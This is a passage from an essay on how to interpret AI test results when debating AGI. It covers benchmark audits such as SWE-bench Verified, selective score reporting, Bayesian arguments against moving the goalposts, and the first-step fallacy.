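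David Chalmers has argued that the comparison with vitalism also fails for consciousness. Vitalists doubted that physical processes could do what living things do, such as grow and reproduce, and biologists answered them by explaining how physical processes do these things. Chalmers thinks that someone could explain everything the brain does and still not have explained why it feels like anything. The encyclopedia article similarly distinguishes what a machine can do and how it works, which public evidence can show, from private experience, which only the one who has it could observe. Some critics say that machines lack this experience. Explaining what a machine does wouldn't refute them, but they can't use the lack of experience to predict what a machine will fail to do.

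### When a pass proves little

Sceptics reply that most tests are only proxies. An employer may use a typing test to choose a secretary because people who type well are often good at the rest of the job. If a candidate wires the keyboard to a machine that types perfectly, the employer can stop trusting the test without changing their idea of a good secretary.

Mind Matters (2025), a website critical of claims about thinking machines, defends the AI effect by arguing that Garry Kasparov had to use general intelligence to learn chess, whereas IBM's engineers built Deep Blue to play it. Skill at chess is good evidence of an ability to learn only if the player had to learn the game, rather than having the skill built in. This is a fair reply about Deep Blue, which could only play chess, but a much weaker one about a general-purpose model that does well on new problems in many subjects, because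 its developers didn't build in the answer to each problem.

Sometimes researchers can show directly that a test is a poor proxy. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors cite a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues in which medical AI models remained accurate when key inputs were missing, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions. If a model answers a question about a scan equally well without the scan, its correct answer isn't evidence that it can read scans.

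Another study they cite compared how people and LLMs rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings were often the same. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings, even if the material included warnings of uncertainty. This is the kind of failure that the Tech Policy Press definition predicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour can hide a different process. Yet the difference in confidence was a difference in behaviour, so the study gives good reason to use more thorough tests but little reason to think that tests can't reveal the difference.

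Sceptics should be equally careful about their own proxies. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence against AGI, including an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years and a report that only a minority of firms had seen meaningful returns. Slow adoption could produce the same figures even if the AI were very capable.

### What benchmark audits show

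Landgrebe and Smith use audits of benchmarks to argue that rising scores are poor evidence of general intelligence. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which a model has to repair a program and automatic tests check the repair. Leading models were scoring nearly 80% when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected repairs that worked. OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions without looking them up, which suggests that those solutions were in the models' training data.

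Landgrebe and Smith count both findings against the models, but the two kinds of fault have opposite effects on the score. A model that remembers solutions looks better than it is, while a test that rejects good repairs makes it look worse. If nobody could solve the 82 flawed problems except by luck or memory, a perfect model would score

$$\frac{500-82}{500}=83.6\%$$

and one that honestly scored 80% would have solved nearly all the fair problems. Of course, a model that passes a flawed test may have done so from memory. If a test requires a function to have a name that the problem description never mentions, a model that guesses the name has probably seen the solution. The score alone can't tell us which effect was larger.

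The audit's 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI checked. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests would be more common among those. The 82 known bad problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark.

When a replacement benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the older benchmark. SWE-bench Pro used private software to keep the answers out of training data. But Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its designers also made the tasks longer and harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much models had relied on memory.

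Companies can also inflate a score by choosing which results to publish. In Chatbot Arena, users compare anonymous answers from two models and pick the better one. Singh and colleagues, whom Landgrebe and Smith cite, found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and released only the best score. If ten versions are equally good and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest rating will on average be about 15 points too high. Landgrebe and Smith see all these problems as cases of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

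The audits weaken an argument for AGI but don't provide one against it, as Landgrebe and Smith accept. They also don't test the permanence premise, since a model that memorised its answers this year might be able to work them out next year.

Landgrebe and Smith's claims about future tests leave them open to the charge of changing the test. They predict that machines will fail tests whose data is constantly renewed and which developers can't optimise for. But they are also confident that nobody can design a lastingly reliable test that developers won't end up optimising for. If a machine passed a renewed test, they could say that its developers must have optimised for that test. They could answer the charge by naming a test now and agreeing to accept the result.

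### How far a pass should change a sceptic's mind

Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that a model lacks X and proposes a test. The sceptic thinks that a model without X has a 10% chance of passing and that a model with X has an 80% chance. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{X missing}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.8}=\frac{0.08}{0.24}=\frac13$$

The sceptic should now think that the model probably has X. Suppose the sceptic instead says, after seeing the result, that a model without X could have passed just as easily, and changes 10% to 80%. Then

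$$P(\text{X missing}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.8\times0.8}{0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.8}=0.8$$

and the sceptic is as confident as before. If 80% was the right figure all along, the test never was a test of X, and a failure would have meant nothing either. A sceptic who would have treated a failure as evidence is using one figure for good news and another for bad.

| Chance of passing without X, according to the sceptic | Belief that X is missing after a pass | Belief that X is missing after a failure |
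|---|---|---|
| 10%, whatever happens | 33% | 95% |
| 80%, whatever happens | 80% | 80% |
| 80% if the model passes, 10% if it fails | 80% | 95% |

By the sceptic's original figures, the model has a 24% chance of passing. If we weight the two possible beliefs in each row by how likely each result is, the average in the top row is 80%, the same as the starting belief, but the average in the bottom row is 91%. The sceptic in the bottom row can expect to become more confident just by arranging a test, so the reasoning must be flawed.

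### When a critic may revise a test

Sometimes the 10% figure was a mistake. Suppose the sceptic reached it by thinking there was a one-in-eight chance that the test contained a shortcut, such as leaked answers. Any model has an 80% chance of passing if there is a shortcut, but a model that lacks X never passes if there isn't one. The chance of passing without X is then $1/8\times0.8=0.1$, as before.

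After a pass, the probability of a shortcut rises from 12.5% to about 42%, so the sceptic has good reason to look for one. If an inspection finds one, the pass no longer distinguishes between the two hypotheses, and the sceptic may return to 80%. Now suppose that the inspection would catch four out of five shortcuts, never gives a false alarm, and finds nothing. The probability that X is missing falls to

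$$\frac{0.08\times0.2}{0.08\times0.2+0.02\times0.2+0.14}=10\%$$

The three numbers, before any multiplication by 0.2, are the probabilities that a model passes when it lacks X and uses a shortcut, when it has X and there is a shortcut, and when it has X and there is no shortcut. The sceptic may therefore blame the test if there is evidence of a fault other than the pass itself, such as answers found in the training data, but not merely by saying that the model must have cheated because it lacks X.

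A sceptic who finds a fault in one test also has to name another on which the two probabilities differ, and be willing to lower their confidence from 80% to a third again if the model passes. Imre Lakatos asked much the same of research programmes when he said that a change to one should predict something new.

The revised standard also has to apply to people. If ordinary people fail it, either they lack general intelligence or general intelligence doesn't require meeting it. Chen and colleagues complain, in Johnson's account, that some standards require perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of a person. Reasons for discounting a success have to apply to people too. A student who had seen the exam answers would not get credit for them, so it is fair to exclude leaked questions from a model's test. But if a model's work doesn't count because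 it built on what others had written, very little human work counts. Turing asked who could be sure that his own original work was not the growth of a seed "planted in him by teaching".

The debate about hallucinations, or false statements by LLMs, shows how a sceptic can improve a bad standard. Chen and colleagues note that people also have false memories and assert them confidently, so people would fail the standard "Intelligent beings don't make things up" too. A commenter on Daily Nous called nikolasdi proposed a better one. A philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers are likely to be weak, and the commenter bet that her warnings would match her actual errors, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable. Researchers can check this by asking both how confident they are in each answer, and the professor might do worse than the commenter expects.

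A change of test can meet all these conditions. ARC Prize had evidence from its 2020 competition that blind search could solve many of its first puzzles, so it wrote new ones, tested them on people and published them for AI developers to attempt.

### The charge against optimists

Optimists can also misread a success. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, accused researchers of the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that an early success must be the first step on a continuous path to human-level intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing a taller tree would bring a monkey closer to the moon, but no monkey could get there by climbing.

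An optimist can answer that progress has continued across very different kinds of tasks. LLMs have gone from short passages of text to long computer programs and unfamiliar games, which is much better evidence than one early success. It still isn't proof, because progress on tasks that don't need X can't show that the same methods will supply X. But sceptics can also use Dreyfus's charge as an excuse to dismiss any success. Anyone who dismisses each new success this way should say which later step will be impossible and why.

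The counter-charge is that optimists keep lowering the standard for AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that some have replaced flexible competence with success on benchmarks, or with the ability to do much of the economy's paid work. In 2023, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* announced that AI had already achieved generality. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors later gave GPT-4, released in 2023, 27 out of 100 on their measure of AGI. Chen and colleagues made their own announcement in February 2026, and OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September. These people can't all have been using the same standard, unless some were announcing something that had already happened.

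The Noema essay replies by comparing the AI of its day to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could already run programs of any kind. On this view, a system can be general before it performs well, so a low score doesn't show that it isn't general. That may be right, but it creates the same problem for optimists that a hidden essence creates for sceptics. If optimists take every failure to show only that the system is an early model, they need to say what would show that it isn't general.

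Announcements that AGI has arrived are weak evidence for the same reason as a sceptic's altered test. Suppose a company would announce AGI 90% of the time if it had built it and 60% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance the company had AGI should raise that to only 27% after the announcement.
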